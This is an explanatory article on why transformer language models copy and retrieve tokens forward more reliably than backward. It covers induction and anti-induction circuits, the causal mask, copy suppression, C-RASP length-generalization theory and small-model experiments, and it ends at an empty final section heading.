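# Forward and backward sequence copying in transformers: why language models repeat a sequence more reliably than they reverse it

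## The copying tasks and the parts of a transformer they use

Transformer language models such as GPT, Llama and Qwen are very good at repeating text from their input. A model asked to repeat the string K R Q M will almost always write K R Q M. Errors are more common when it is asked to reverse the string and write M Q R K. Models also name the letter that follows R in the original string more reliably than the letter that comes before it.

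These models can reverse a string, but they do it less accurately than they repeat one. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, prompted four open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families with strings of 10 to 50 characters. Every model was more accurate on the forward tasks, at every length and with every form of prompt. Larger models, and versions with extra training in following instructions, got more of the backward answers right, although some gap remained. Models also make mistakes in forward copying when strings are long and have little variety. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports tests of leading models on strings built from only two symbols, between 128 and about 4,000 symbols long, and every model's accuracy fell as the strings grew.

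### Tokens, training and examples in the prompt

Before a language model receives a text, software splits it into tokens. A token is often a word or a piece of a word, and sometimes a single character. A model that receives "table" as one token has no separate letters to reverse. Veitsman and colleagues put spaces between their letters and digits so that each one became a separate token. In the strings below, each capital letter counts as one token.

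A language model does next-token prediction, which means it computes a probability for each token that might follow the tokens so far. To produce a longer answer, the software picks a token (in the copying experiments, always the most probable one), appends it to the input and runs the model again. The model therefore copies a string through separate predictions, each with the earlier part of the copy in its input.

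Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its computations, so that the model gives a higher probability to each actual next token in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of text chosen for a particular purpose. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests.

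A prompt can convey a task through worked examples, called in-context examples, without changing the model's parameters. For instance, a prompt might contain the lines "D F T : T F D" and "W B H : H B W", followed by the unfinished line "K R Q M :". A capable model can continue with M Q R K, even though the prompt contains no instruction to reverse the letters. Veitsman and colleagues typically put five in-context examples in their prompts.

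### The ten tasks

Forward copying means writing out a sequence from the context in its original order, and backward copying means writing it out from last token to first. In retrieval, the prompt ends with a query token that occurred earlier, and the answer is the single token right after that earlier occurrence (right retrieval) or right before it (left retrieval).

Each task has a version with unique tokens and a version with repeated ones. For copying, "unique" means that no token occurs twice in the sequence. For retrieval, it means only that the query token occurs once in the context, and other tokens may repeat. If the query token occurs several times, the task has to specify which occurrence counts, so Veitsman and colleagues use one version for the first and another for the last. This gives ten tasks, which two short strings can illustrate.

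| Task | String in the context | Query token | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward copying, unique tokens | K R Q M | none | K R Q M |
| Backward copying, unique tokens | K R Q M | none | M Q R K |
| Forward copying, repeated tokens | K R Q M R T | none | K R Q M R T |
| Backward copying, repeated tokens | K R Q M R T | none | T R M Q R K |
| Right retrieval, unique query token | K R Q M | R | Q |
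| Left retrieval, unique query token | K R Q M | R | K |
| Right retrieval, first occurrence | K R Q M R T | R | Q |
| Left retrieval, first occurrence | K R Q M R T | R | K |
| Right retrieval, last occurrence | K R Q M R T | R | T |
| Left retrieval, last occurrence | K R Q M R T | R | M |

The strings in the experiments are harder because the query token can occur more than once. In one example from the paper, c 8 r 5 r 5 r 3 r 6 r 0, the query token r occurs five times. Its first occurrence is between 8 and 5, and its last is between 6 and 0.

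Copying a sequence of unique tokens amounts to repeatedly retrieving the neighbour of the latest token. Suppose the original sequence is K R Q M. In the forward task, a model that has written K R must next write Q, the right neighbour of R. In the backward task, a model that has written M Q must next write R, the left neighbour of Q. Only choosing the first token and stopping when the sequence runs out need separate treatment. An account of how models retrieve one neighbour can therefore also explain how they copy whole strings.

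Repeated tokens make copying ambiguous. Halfway through a forward copy of K R Q M R T, the latest token may be R, which is followed by Q in one place and T in another. Looking up R alone does not determine the next token. Including the token before it does, since K R leads to Q and M R leads to T, but this too fails when a longer sequence repeats. In *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed that GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of that period, copied random strings of up to 80 digits almost perfectly but could not manage more than about 30 digits when all of them were the same. Comparing recent tokens does not help in such a string, so the model would have to count or keep track of its place. Backward copying has the same ambiguity, because a repeated token can also have different left neighbours.

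Repetition, length and unfamiliar tokens all make copying harder for reasons unrelated to direction, so a fair comparison has to hold them fixed. Veitsman and colleagues did this with matched pairs, in which right and left retrieval use the same string and query token and only the required answer differs. Any gap between the two scores then has to come from the direction itself or from the wording of the instructions, since "left" and "reverse" might be harder to follow. The gap persisted when prompts contained examples and no instructions, so the wording alone does not explain it.

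Earlier experiments by Qian and colleagues, from 2022, found a similar gap but lacked such matching. The same GPT-3 that copied 80 random digits did poorly at reversing lists of more than about 20 items. Because the lists contained nouns while the copying test used digits, and the prompts also differed, the result only suggests a directional effect.

### Attention heads, layers and positions

To find a neighbour of R, a transformer has to move information from one position in the text to another, which it does with attention heads. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, describes attention in terms of three vectors that the model computes at every position. The query encodes what the head is to match at the current position. The key encodes what a position offers for matching, and the value encodes what the head will take from that position if the match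 is good.

For a query at position t and a key at position i, the head takes the dot product q(t)·k(i), which is large when the two vectors point the same way, and divides it by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. A function called softmax then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one:

a(t, i) = exp(q(t)·k(i)/√d) / Σ exp(q(t)·k(j)/√d), with the sum running over all positions j up to t.

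The head's result at position t is the weighted sum of the values, Σ a(t, i) v(i). Suppose there are four positions with scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0. The first receives a weight of about 0.95 and the others less than 0.02 each, so the result is nearly a copy of the first value. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the two halves of this computation are separable. Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while values determine what it is. A head can therefore match a position because of one token and copy information about another, which is what retrieving a neighbour requires.

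Each position also has a running vector, called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token at that position. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it, so the residual stream is always the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of the earlier layers. A layer typically contains many attention heads working in parallel, followed by a block that processes each position separately. GPT-3 has 96 such layers.

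Depth matters because a head can use the output of heads in earlier layers, but not the output of other heads in its own layer. In K R Q M, the starting vector at Q contains no information about the R before it. For a later R to match the position of Q, a head in an earlier layer must first write "R came before" into the residual stream there. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason right retrieval takes two attention layers. A circuit is a set of heads in different layers that together carry out one computation.

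The causal mask lets each position read only itself and earlier positions, which is why the sums above stop at t. Without it, a model in training could read the token it has to predict. The mask still allows reversal, because the whole original string comes before the answer whether the model copies forward or backward. But while the model processes that string, the position of Q can contain information about R, which comes before it, and not about M, which comes after it.

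Attention as described so far ignores order, so a transformer also needs a position encoding. GPT-2 uses absolute encoding, which gives each position its own vector and adds it to the vector of the token there. Llama uses rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on their positions only through the distance between them, so shifting the whole text by a hundred places leaves it unchanged. Under either scheme, a head can learn to attend to the previous position.

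Qian and colleagues offer a rival explanation for the trouble with reversal, based on token positions. If K R Q M is followed by a separator and then a forward copy, every copied token stands five places after its original. In a backward copy the distances are two, four, six and eight, so a model that located its source by distance would need a new distance at each step. This may well contribute to errors in long reversals. It cannot fully explain the trouble, because left retrieval is also less accurate than right retrieval, and in those tasks the model produces only one token, so the distance doesn't change between steps.

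### Where the question came from

*Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026), a collection of small tests for comparing network designs, traces the copying task to work on Neural Turing Machines in 2014 and the reversal task to work on networks with added memory in 2015. Its own versions use strings of 128 tokens and small models trained on each task separately. These tests measure what a design can learn when trained to copy or reverse. What a model learns about either task from ordinary text is a separate question, which became easier to ask once researchers had found a copying mechanism inside language models.

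In 2021, Elhage and colleagues studied very small transformers with two layers of attention and nothing else, and found what they named induction heads. These were some of the heads in the second layer, which matched the current token to an earlier occurrence of it and raised the probability of the token that had followed. They did the same on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. Induction heads are ordinary attention heads that learn this behavior during training.

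Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then followed 34 transformers through training and made the much broader argument that induction heads may account for most of the ability of language models to predict better as the context gets longer. They had causal evidence for this in small models but relied mainly on correlations in large ones. The narrower claim that many models contain heads which continue a repeated sequence to the right is better supported, and the explanation of the copying gap needs only this claim.

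Veitsman and colleagues originally set out to test whether large-scale pretraining frees transformers from limits that theory predicts for small ones, using retrieval and copying tasks. They reasoned that, by symmetry, there should also be anti-induction heads, which match the current token to an earlier occurrence and promote the token that preceded it. When the models did worse on the leftward tasks, they called the result an induction-versus-anti-induction asymmetry and proposed that pretraining strengthens induction heads more than anti-induction heads. The paper later appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS as *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (Jobanputra, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025), with its first two authors in the opposite order. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) has since defined a separate score for each kind of head, so that researchers can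 measure both in the same model.

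## How a transformer can copy in each direction

To continue a copy, a model has to find where the latest token it produced appears in the original string, then output the next token if it is copying forward or the previous token if it is copying backward. Two attention heads in different layers are enough for either direction.

The earlier head is a previous-token head in both cases. It attends from every position to the position before it and adds the identity of the token there to the residual stream. Take a retrieval prompt that consists of K R Q M, a separator and the query token Q. Once the previous-token head has run, every position holds its own token and also the token before it:

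| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | K | R | Q | M | separator | Q |
| Stored predecessor | start marker | K | R | Q | M | separator |

The start marker is a special token placed before the first token of the text. The model makes its prediction at position 6, where the answer is M in right retrieval and R in left retrieval. M is directly above the stored Q at position 4, and R is directly below the token Q at position 3. In right retrieval, the later head searches the stored row for Q and reads the answer from the token row. In left retrieval, it searches the token row and reads from the stored row.

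### The induction circuit

To find the right neighbour, the later head searches the row of stored predecessors. Its query at position 6 encodes Q, and its keys encode what the previous-token head stored at each position. Only position 4 has a stored Q, so it gets nearly all the attention. The head's values encode the tokens themselves, so the head copies M from position 4 and raises its probability.

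Olsson and colleagues named induction heads after inductive reasoning: if B came after A earlier in a text, B will probably come after A again. They identify an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and make the model more likely to predict that token. Heads do this to varying degrees, so there is no sharp boundary between induction heads and other heads, although some score far above chance. The definition does not specify how a head finds the right position. Olsson and colleagues defined the heads by behavior because the weights of large models are much harder to analyse than those of the two-layer models in which researchers first traced the circuit.

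### The anti-induction circuit

To copy the left neighbour, the later head matches its query against the row of tokens and copies from the row of stored predecessors. The query at position 6 again encodes Q, but the keys now encode each position's own token, so the head attends to the earlier Q at position 3. The value there encodes the stored predecessor, R. The head doesn't need to attend to position 2, where R itself stands, because the previous-token head has already copied R to position 3.

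Veitsman and colleagues relate induction and anti-induction heads to retrieval heads, a broader class defined earlier by other researchers. When the model copies a passage, a retrieval head attends most strongly to the token being copied. An induction head does this in forward copying. An anti-induction head fits the definition less well, since in the example it attends to Q while the model copies R. Veitsman and colleagues left the exact relation between the classes for later work.

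An anti-induction head can match a token to itself, a problem that induction heads mostly avoid. The Q at position 6 matches itself as well as it matches the Q at position 3, but the predecessor stored at position 6 is the separator, which is the wrong answer. In a backward copy that has reached M Q, the predecessor stored at the current position is M, the token that the model wrote one step earlier. A head that divided its attention evenly between the two Qs would promote M as much as R. It therefore needs some way to favour the earlier occurrence, such as a position encoding that lowers the score at distance zero. An induction head has this problem only when the same token occurs twice in a row, because only then does the current position hold a stored copy of its own token. The model has to learn this preference for the earlier occurrence in training, but the remedy is simple enough that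 self-matching probably explains little of the copying gap.

### The two circuits in algebra

Let e(i) be the starting vector of the token at position i. Let P be the previous-token head's value-output matrix, which converts the vector at the position it attends to into the vector it adds to the residual stream. If this head attends only to the previous position, the residual stream at position i becomes

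r(i) = e(i) + P e(i−1).

The later head computes its queries, keys and values from these sums. From position t, its score for position i is r(t)·S r(i) / √d, where the matrix S combines the head's query and key weights. This product expands into four terms. Neither circuit needs the two that contain e(t−1), the token before the current one. Of the other two, e(t)·S e(i) compares the current token with the token at position i, and e(t)·S P e(i−1) compares it with the token at position i−1, which is also stored at position i.

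The output splits in the same way. With C for the later head's value-output matrix and a(t, i) for its attention weights, the output is Σ a(t, i) C e(i), which carries tokens, plus Σ a(t, i) C P e(i−1), which carries stored predecessors. Each circuit uses one part of the score and one part of the output:

| | Induction | Anti-induction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score | e(t)·S P e(i−1) / √d | e(t)·S e(i) / √d |
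| Output | Σ a(t, i) C e(i) | Σ a(t, i) C P e(i−1) |
| The previous-token head's output enters the later head's | keys | values |
| Position found for the current token Q | 4 | 3 |
| Answer | M | R |

Two heads compose when the later one uses what the earlier one wrote. Induction relies on K-composition, in which the previous-token head's output enters the later head's keys, so P appears in the score. Anti-induction relies on V-composition, in which that output enters the later head's values instead, so P appears in the later head's output.

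A last matrix, U, turns the final residual stream into a logit for every token in the vocabulary, a raw score that the final softmax converts into a probability. Induction requires S P to give a high score only when the two tokens are the same, and U C to give the highest logit to the token at the position found. Anti-induction requires S to match the tokens without P, and U C P to give the highest logit to the stored predecessor. The answer in anti-induction therefore passes through the value-output matrices of two heads, P and then C, while in induction it passes through C alone and only the token used for the match passes through P.

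Each head must also copy only one of the two tokens stored at the position it attends to. The residual stream at position 3 contains both Q and R, so an anti-induction head that copied all of it would promote Q along with R. An induction head has the same problem at position 4, which contains M and a stored Q. Training can solve this problem if P writes predecessors into different directions of the residual stream from those that encode a position's own token. The equations leave out the position encoding, the other heads and the blocks that process each position separately, so they describe only the simplest version of each circuit.

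The outputs of all heads add up in the residual stream, so both circuits can act on the same input. Suppose a model is reversing K R Q M and has written M Q. The anti-induction circuit promotes R, while the induction circuit promotes M, which followed Q in the original. If the induction heads were strong, the anti-induction circuit would have to outweigh them for the model to reverse the string. This conflict may have little effect in practice, since removing the induction heads hardly changed backward copying in the experiments by Veitsman and colleagues.

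### What the causal mask rules out

The causal mask rules out an exact mirror image of the induction circuit, which would work differently from anti-induction. The mirror image would need a head that stores the next token at each position, so that position 2 held both R and a stored Q, but position 2 cannot read position 3. If it could, a later head could match the current Q against the stored tokens, attend to position 2 and read R there, which would again be K-composition.

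The mask also rules out a forward version of anti-induction, in which the later head would attend to the Q at position 3 and read a stored M, because a position can store only tokens that come before it. A circuit that relies on stored neighbours must therefore use them in the keys to return a right neighbour and in the values to return a left neighbour.

This difference follows from the definitions and doesn't by itself make left retrieval harder. Each circuit needs two heads in two layers. Veitsman and colleagues also wrote a short program for each in C-RASP, a small formal language of counting operations, and the two programs differ only in the last line.

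Still, a model might plausibly learn V-composition more slowly. Suppose the previous-token head transmits tokens at only 80 percent of full strength. In induction, this weakens the match, for example from a score of 10 to 8. If the context has 50 positions and the other 49 score zero, the right position still receives 98 percent of the attention. In anti-induction, the same loss weakens the answer. If the answer's logit falls from 10 to 8, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens whose other logits are all zero, the answer's probability falls from 18 percent to 3 percent. These numbers are invented, and larger weights in the later head would make up for the loss. Anti-induction could therefore need more training before it becomes useful, but the example doesn't imply a limit on what a model can eventually learn.

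The closest test of this idea is indirect. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* reports on models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters whose pretraining data included random sequences followed by their reversals. Anti-induction scores peaked at about 0.04 across all training conditions, whereas induction scores came close to 1 in the two smaller model sizes. This would happen if models learn V-composition slowly, but also if ordinary text, which still made up most of the training data, doesn't reward backward copying. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that gives a model equally frequent practice in both directions and tracks how quickly each circuit forms. Veitsman and colleagues favour the data explanation because they consider induction the more natural task.

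The argument from the causal mask also covers only circuits that start with a previous-token head. A model with absolute position encoding, such as GPT-2, could in principle use another method, because it adds a vector for each position to the residual stream. One head can match the current Q to the Q at position 3 and copy the position vector for 3 to the current position. A later head can turn this vector into a query for position 2 and read R, or for position 4 and read M. This is Q-composition, since the earlier head's output enters the later head's queries. The two directions differ only in whether the model subtracts one from the position or adds one. Llama's rotary encoding adds no position vectors to the residual stream, so a Llama model would first have to work out the positions some other way.

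### Copying by distance

A model might also copy by distance alone. Qian and colleagues base their rival explanation on this possibility. Copying by distance would be especially useful when tokens repeat, because matching is then ambiguous.

Let the string occupy positions 1 to N, with the separator at position N+1. The model predicts the i-th token of the copy from position N+i, so it predicts the first one from the separator. In forward copying the source of that token is position i, and the distance is

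(N+i) − i = N.

In backward copying the source is position N+1−i, and the distance is

(N+i) − (N+1−i) = 2i − 1.

For K R Q M, the forward distance is 4 for every token, and the backward distances are 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each distance is one less than the distance between the copied token and its original, because the model predicts each token from the position before it.

With rotary encoding, a single head tuned to attend N positions back could supply every token of a forward copy. In a backward copy, the head would have to attend two positions further back for each new token, so the model would need to keep a running count of the tokens it has written.

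Absolute encoding treats the directions more evenly. In a backward copy the distance changes, but the sum of the two positions does not:

(N+i) + (N+1−i) = 2N + 1.

To reverse a four-token string, the predicting positions 5, 6, 7 and 8 must attend to positions 4, 3, 2 and 1, so each pair adds up to 9. A head that can read absolute positions can learn to pair positions by a constant sum as well as by a constant difference. With rotary encoding, position affects attention scores only through differences. Even with absolute encoding, forward copying has an advantage, because the difference stays the same when the string appears later in the prompt, while the sum changes.

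The constant distance in forward copying is a limited advantage because it equals the length of the string. The model therefore has to determine it again for each length, whereas the backward distances begin 1, 3, 5 for every string. In Veitsman and colleagues' copying prompts, all the worked examples had five tokens, but the strings the model had to copy had up to 50. A head that reused the distance from the examples would have attended to the wrong place in the longer strings.

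Veitsman and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch, and the results give little sign that rotary encoding makes forward copying easy. Rotary models trained directly on strings of unique tokens did not copy longer strings perfectly in either direction. Models with absolute encoding did, and so did rotary models that had learned only to retrieve one neighbour and then applied this repeatedly. Veitsman and colleagues left open whether the failure came from rotary encoding itself or from how they trained the models.

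### The first and last tokens

The separator is a special case because no token of the copy exists yet. Backward copying is easier than forward copying at this step. Its first output is M, the token right before the separator, and the previous-token head has already stored M at the separator's position, so the model only has to read it out. Self-matching, which causes problems later in a backward copy, gives the right answer here because the separator matches itself and its stored predecessor is M.

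Forward copying starts with K, at the far end of the string. If the separator hasn't occurred before, an induction head has nothing to match it with. The separator must then act as the start marker, so that its query matches the start marker stored at K's position. Veitsman and colleagues add this condition to their formal program for copying.

Worked examples in the prompt also make both directions harder. Suppose a prompt for reversal contains "D F T : T F D" and then "K R Q M :". At the final colon, the induction circuit finds the earlier colon and promotes T, the token that followed it, although the right answer is M. In a prompt for forward copying, it would promote D when the right answer is K. The model has to override the induction circuit and take its first token from the new string.

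Each circuit can also supply a signal to stop. After a forward copy reaches M, induction leads to the separator, which followed M in the original. After a backward copy reaches K, anti-induction leads to the start marker stored at K's position. The model can learn to end its answer when a circuit leads to either token.

### Copy suppression and the other meaning of "anti-induction"

Some researchers use "anti-induction" for a different function. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied what they call negative heads, which mainly make particular continuations less likely. They call some of these anti-induction heads because they do the opposite of induction: they find an earlier occurrence of the current token and lower the probability of the token that followed it. After K R Q M and a second Q, an anti-induction head in Veitsman and colleagues' sense promotes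 R, while one in McDougall and colleagues' sense makes M less likely.

McDougall and colleagues looked most closely at L10H7, a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. They explain its behavior as copy suppression, which has three steps. First, earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the context. The head then attends to the earlier occurrence of that token, and finally lowers the token's logit. Given "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends to the first "love" and makes a second one less likely, which leaves more probability for "war".

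In the algebra above, the query of a copy-suppression head encodes the token the model is about to predict, not the current token. The head's output has the opposite sign from an induction head's, so U C e(i) lowers the logit of the token at position i. McDougall and colleagues checked both properties in the weights of L10H7. They built a query from each token in the vocabulary, as though the model were predicting it, and for about 96 percent of tokens the best-matching key was the same token's. In about 85 percent of cases, the token the head attended to was among the ten whose logits fell most.

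To estimate how much of the head's effect comes from copy suppression, they removed everything else the head does and ran the model on a large collection of web text. They measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and compared it with the change from removing the head's direct effect on the output altogether. By this measure, copy suppression accounts for 76.9 percent of the head's effect. They did not establish why training produces such heads. Their suggested explanations include that the heads correct a tendency of earlier layers to copy too readily and that they keep the model from being overconfident.

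L10H7 also worked more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 Small against the correct continuation of repeated random tokens. Across several families of models, heads that worked against such continuations also tended to suppress copied names in ordinary sentences. This supports the view that copy suppression is a general function and that "anti-induction", as McDougall and colleagues use the word, is one case of it. Copy suppression acts on any predicted token that already appears in the context, whatever the direction of copying. It should therefore oppose R in a backward copy just as it opposes M in a forward one, so it doesn't obviously explain why models copy more reliably forward than backward.

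Veitsman and colleagues score heads for copying by attention alone. For each token in the copy, a head's induction score depends on how much it attends to the token after the matching one in the original, and its anti-induction score depends on how much it attends to the matching token itself. In a forward copy, a copy-suppression head attends to the token the model is about to write, so it could get a high induction score even though it makes that token less likely. A head could also get a high anti-induction score by attending to the matching token without reading the predecessor stored there. To show what a head contributes, researchers have to intervene on the keys and values and see whether the copy changes.

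## Theory and small models: are the two directions equally hard?

In theory, copying backward is no harder than copying forward. Every copying or retrieval task with a guarantee in one direction has the same guarantee in the other. Small transformers with absolute position encoding, trained from scratch on one task at a time, also succeeded and failed on the same tasks in both directions. The evidence is weaker for rotary encoding, which the Llama and Qwen models use, and the theory doesn't cover how quickly a model learns each direction.

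A large enough transformer can copy a string of fixed length in either direction by storing the position to copy from at each step. A four-token string requires four stored pairs of positions, and a longer string requires more. The theory is therefore about length generalization, which means giving correct answers on inputs longer than any seen in training. That requires one method that works at every length.

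### C-RASP and its guarantee

C-RASP (Counting RASP) descends from RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) added operations on positions to C-RASP. "C-RASP" here means their extended version.

A C-RASP program is a list of lines, each of which computes a truth value or a count at every position i of the input. A line can

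- check whether the token at i is a particular one, such as R;
- combine truth values from earlier lines with "and" and "not";
- count the positions up to and including i where an earlier truth value holds, or only those at fixed distances from i, such as i−1;
- add, subtract or compare counts that belong to the same position, or choose between two of them;
- check where i falls in a repeating cycle, for example whether it is odd or even.

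These rules exclude most uses of position. A program can attend a fixed number of places back, such as one or ten, but not N places back when N is the length of the string. This excludes copying by distance, which would let a rotary model copy forward with a single head. The program has to match tokens instead, as both the induction and anti-induction circuits do.

Huang and colleagues proved that transformers generalize to longer inputs on any task with a C-RASP program, provided that training follows an idealized procedure. For each context size n, the procedure selects from all transformers that answer correctly on every input up to length n/2. It picks one close to the simplest, by a measure that includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the strength of attention based on position alone. If the task has a C-RASP program, then once n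 is large enough, the chosen transformer also answers correctly on all inputs of length between n/2 and n.

The proof works by elimination. The simplicity measure limits the procedure to a finite set of algorithms, even as n grows. The procedure rules out an algorithm that gives a wrong answer at some length once the training inputs reach that length. After it has ruled out every wrong algorithm in the set, every transformer it picks is correct up to its full context size.

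The proof connects transformers of different sizes through a Limit Transformer, a transformer with unlimited context that can use position only in repeating cycles and over bounded distances. The theorem shows that the procedure generalizes with transformers of bounded complexity exactly when a Limit Transformer can compute the task. Huang and colleagues proved that every C-RASP program translates into a Limit Transformer, but they did not prove the converse. The lack of a program therefore doesn't prove that training will fail.

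The evidence that transformers fail on such tasks comes mainly from experiments. Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Their tasks included 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of these languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalized on the 13 and failed on the four. Forward copying followed the same pattern. The transformers generalized when all tokens were unique and failed when tokens repeated.

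### One program for both directions

Huang and colleagues wrote a program for right retrieval. Veitsman and colleagues later added left retrieval by changing only the last line. The table shows both versions run on K R Q M, followed by a separator and the query token Q. In the definitions, a, b and s stand for any tokens.

| Line | True at position i if | Result at the final Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The predecessor is a | position i−1 holds a | separator |
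| 2. The pair a b has occurred | some position up to i holds b and has predecessor a | K R, R Q, Q M, M separator, separator Q |
| 3. The next token is a (right) | position i holds s, and the pair s a has occurred | M, from the pair Q M |
| 4. The next token is a (left) | position i holds s, and the pair a s has occurred | R, from the pair R Q |

Right and left retrieval both use lines 1 and 2. Line 1 performs the same function as the previous-token head. Line 2 counts how often each pair has occurred and checks that the count is at least one. Right retrieval then uses line 3 to look up the current token as the first member of a pair, while left retrieval uses line 4 to look it up as the second. Copying a string of unique tokens repeats this lookup for each new token.

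Line 4 needs a small correction. The separator comes right before the final Q, so the pair "separator Q" has also occurred, and the line returns the separator along with R if the separator counts as an ordinary token. Anti-induction heads have the same self-matching problem. Excluding the current position from the count in line 2 fixes it, and C-RASP's existing operations allow this, so there is still a C-RASP program for left retrieval.

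The two versions are this similar partly because C-RASP doesn't represent a difference between the circuits. Once line 2 has recorded the pair R Q, a program can look it up as easily by R as by Q. C-RASP has no keys or values, so we can't conclude from the existence of both programs that K-composition and V-composition are equally easy to learn.

The program is also inefficient because line 2 needs a separate truth value for every possible pair, which means 676 values for an alphabet of 26 letters and 10 billion for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The theorem assumes a fixed vocabulary, so these numbers don't affect whether a program exists. An induction head doesn't need these values because it compares vectors.

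The fixed vocabulary weakens the guarantee for copying unique tokens, because a string without repeats can't be longer than the vocabulary. Long enough training inputs would include every such string, leaving nothing longer to generalize to. But Huang and colleagues treat this kind of copying as a special case of a task defined for all strings, which is to predict each next token in proportion to how often it has followed the current one. If Q has followed R twice and T has followed R once, the right prediction after R is Q with probability 2/3 and T with probability 1/3. Inputs for this task can grow without limit, so the guarantee is meaningful for it. The same reasoning applies to a leftward version, which would predict tokens in proportion to how often they have preceded the current one.

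### First and last occurrences

If the query token occurs several times, the program has to find the right occurrence. It can easily find the first by marking each position where the count of that position's token so far, including that position, is exactly one. In K R Q M R T, this marks the R at position 2 but not the one at position 5.

Right retrieval then records only pairs whose first member has the mark. This keeps R Q and drops R T, so the answer for the query R is Q. Left retrieval must apply the condition to the second member, which keeps K R and drops M R, so the answer is K. Veitsman and colleagues print both versions with the condition on the first member, which would keep M R in left retrieval. Moving the condition requires no new operation, so their conclusion that both tasks have programs still holds.

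No C-RASP program can retrieve from the last occurrence in either direction. A position can determine that its token hasn't occurred before, but the causal mask prevents it from determining that the token won't occur again. The final position can attend to the whole string and count two occurrences of R, but it would then have to find the position where that count reached two, and C-RASP can compare only counts at the same position.

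This explanation is informal. The formal proof uses a simpler problem, which is to decide whether the last non-filler token is b in a string of a's, b's and filler e's. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can solve it. The filler after the last a or b can be longer than any fixed distance a program can look back, and the number of a's and b's doesn't determine which came last.

Veitsman and colleagues then showed that a program for retrieving a neighbour of the last occurrence would also solve this problem, so no such program exists. Suppose that R is always followed by either T or M, and that any amount of filler (e) may come between these pairs. In the string R T R M e e e e, the right neighbour of the last R is M, which is also the last token other than filler. The same argument works for left retrieval. The theory therefore predicts a difference between first and last occurrences,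 but none between left and right.

### Why repeated tokens are a problem in both directions

Copying a string with repeated tokens has no C-RASP program either, and this proof depends on how much information must pass from the original to the copy. Suppose Alice has the first half of an input, which is N tokens long, and Bob has the second half. Bob wants to run the transformer's computation on his half, and Alice may send him a message. In general, he might need all of her tokens, because his positions can attend to any of hers.

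For the restricted Limit Transformers, Huang and colleagues proved that a message of C log N bits is enough, where C depends on the transformer but not on N. Attention in these transformers depends mostly on which tokens are present, and only in limited ways on their positions. Alice's positions therefore fall into a limited number of groups, and positions within a group have the same keys. She only has to send a summary of each group, such as a count, and a count of up to N takes about log₂ N bits.

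Bob needs much more than this to copy an arbitrary string. Even with only two possible symbols, there are 2^N strings of length N, so Alice has to send N bits to identify hers. If C were 20, an invented value, the message for a string of a million symbols would contain about 400 bits. Bob would need a million, so this transformer couldn't copy every such string. For a string of 100 symbols, the message could contain about 133 bits, more than the 100 Bob needs, so the argument wouldn't rule anything out. A model can therefore copy short repetitive strings perfectly without contradicting the theorem.

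Bob needs the same N bits whether he writes the string forward or backward, so Veitsman and colleagues extended the result to backward copying without changing the proof.

The problem doesn't arise when tokens are unique, because Alice can send a list of the pairs that occurred. With a fixed vocabulary, the maximum size of this list doesn't depend on N. When tokens repeat, the list no longer determines the string, and recording longer stretches helps only until those stretches repeat too.

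A transformer can still learn to copy repeated tokens up to a chosen length, for instance by storing pairs of positions. But Huang and colleagues showed that the transformers their procedure selects for this task must grow in depth, number of heads, size of weights or precision as the input gets longer.

### Small transformers with absolute positions

Veitsman and colleagues tested these predictions on all ten tasks. For each task, they trained a small transformer, starting from random parameters, on strings of up to 50 tokens. Training stopped once the model answered every test string of up to 50 tokens correctly, or after 30,000 steps of 64 newly generated strings each. They then tested the models on strings of 51 to 100 and 101 to 150 tokens.

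With absolute positions, the models generalized on exactly the tasks that have a C-RASP program. The results were the same in both directions:

| Task, in both directions | C-RASP program | Layers, heads, width | Generalized to longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, unique query token | yes | 2, 4, 64 | yes |
| Copying, unique tokens | yes | 2, 4, 64 | yes |
| Retrieval, first occurrence | yes | 4, 4, 64 | yes |
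| Retrieval, last occurrence | no | 4, 4, 256 | no |
| Copying, repeated tokens | no | 4, 4, 256 | no |

The models that failed were larger than those that succeeded, so a simple lack of size is unlikely to explain the failures.

Veitsman and colleagues chose these sizes by trying 54 combinations of layers, heads, width and learning rate. Among the models that were perfect on shorter strings, they kept the one that did best on strings of 51 to 100 tokens, choosing the simplest if there was a tie. Both directions of unique-token copying got the same size, which is mild evidence that neither direction needs a bigger network than the other. The search was coarse, though, since it covered only one, two or four layers and three widths.

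Because the search used the strings of 51 to 100 tokens to help select the models, only the strings of 101 to 150 tokens give an independent test. The reported accuracies also average three runs that had reached 100 percent at the training lengths, so they exclude runs that failed to learn the task. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find a solution that generalizes in either direction, but not how often it does so without this selection.

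### The open question about rotary models

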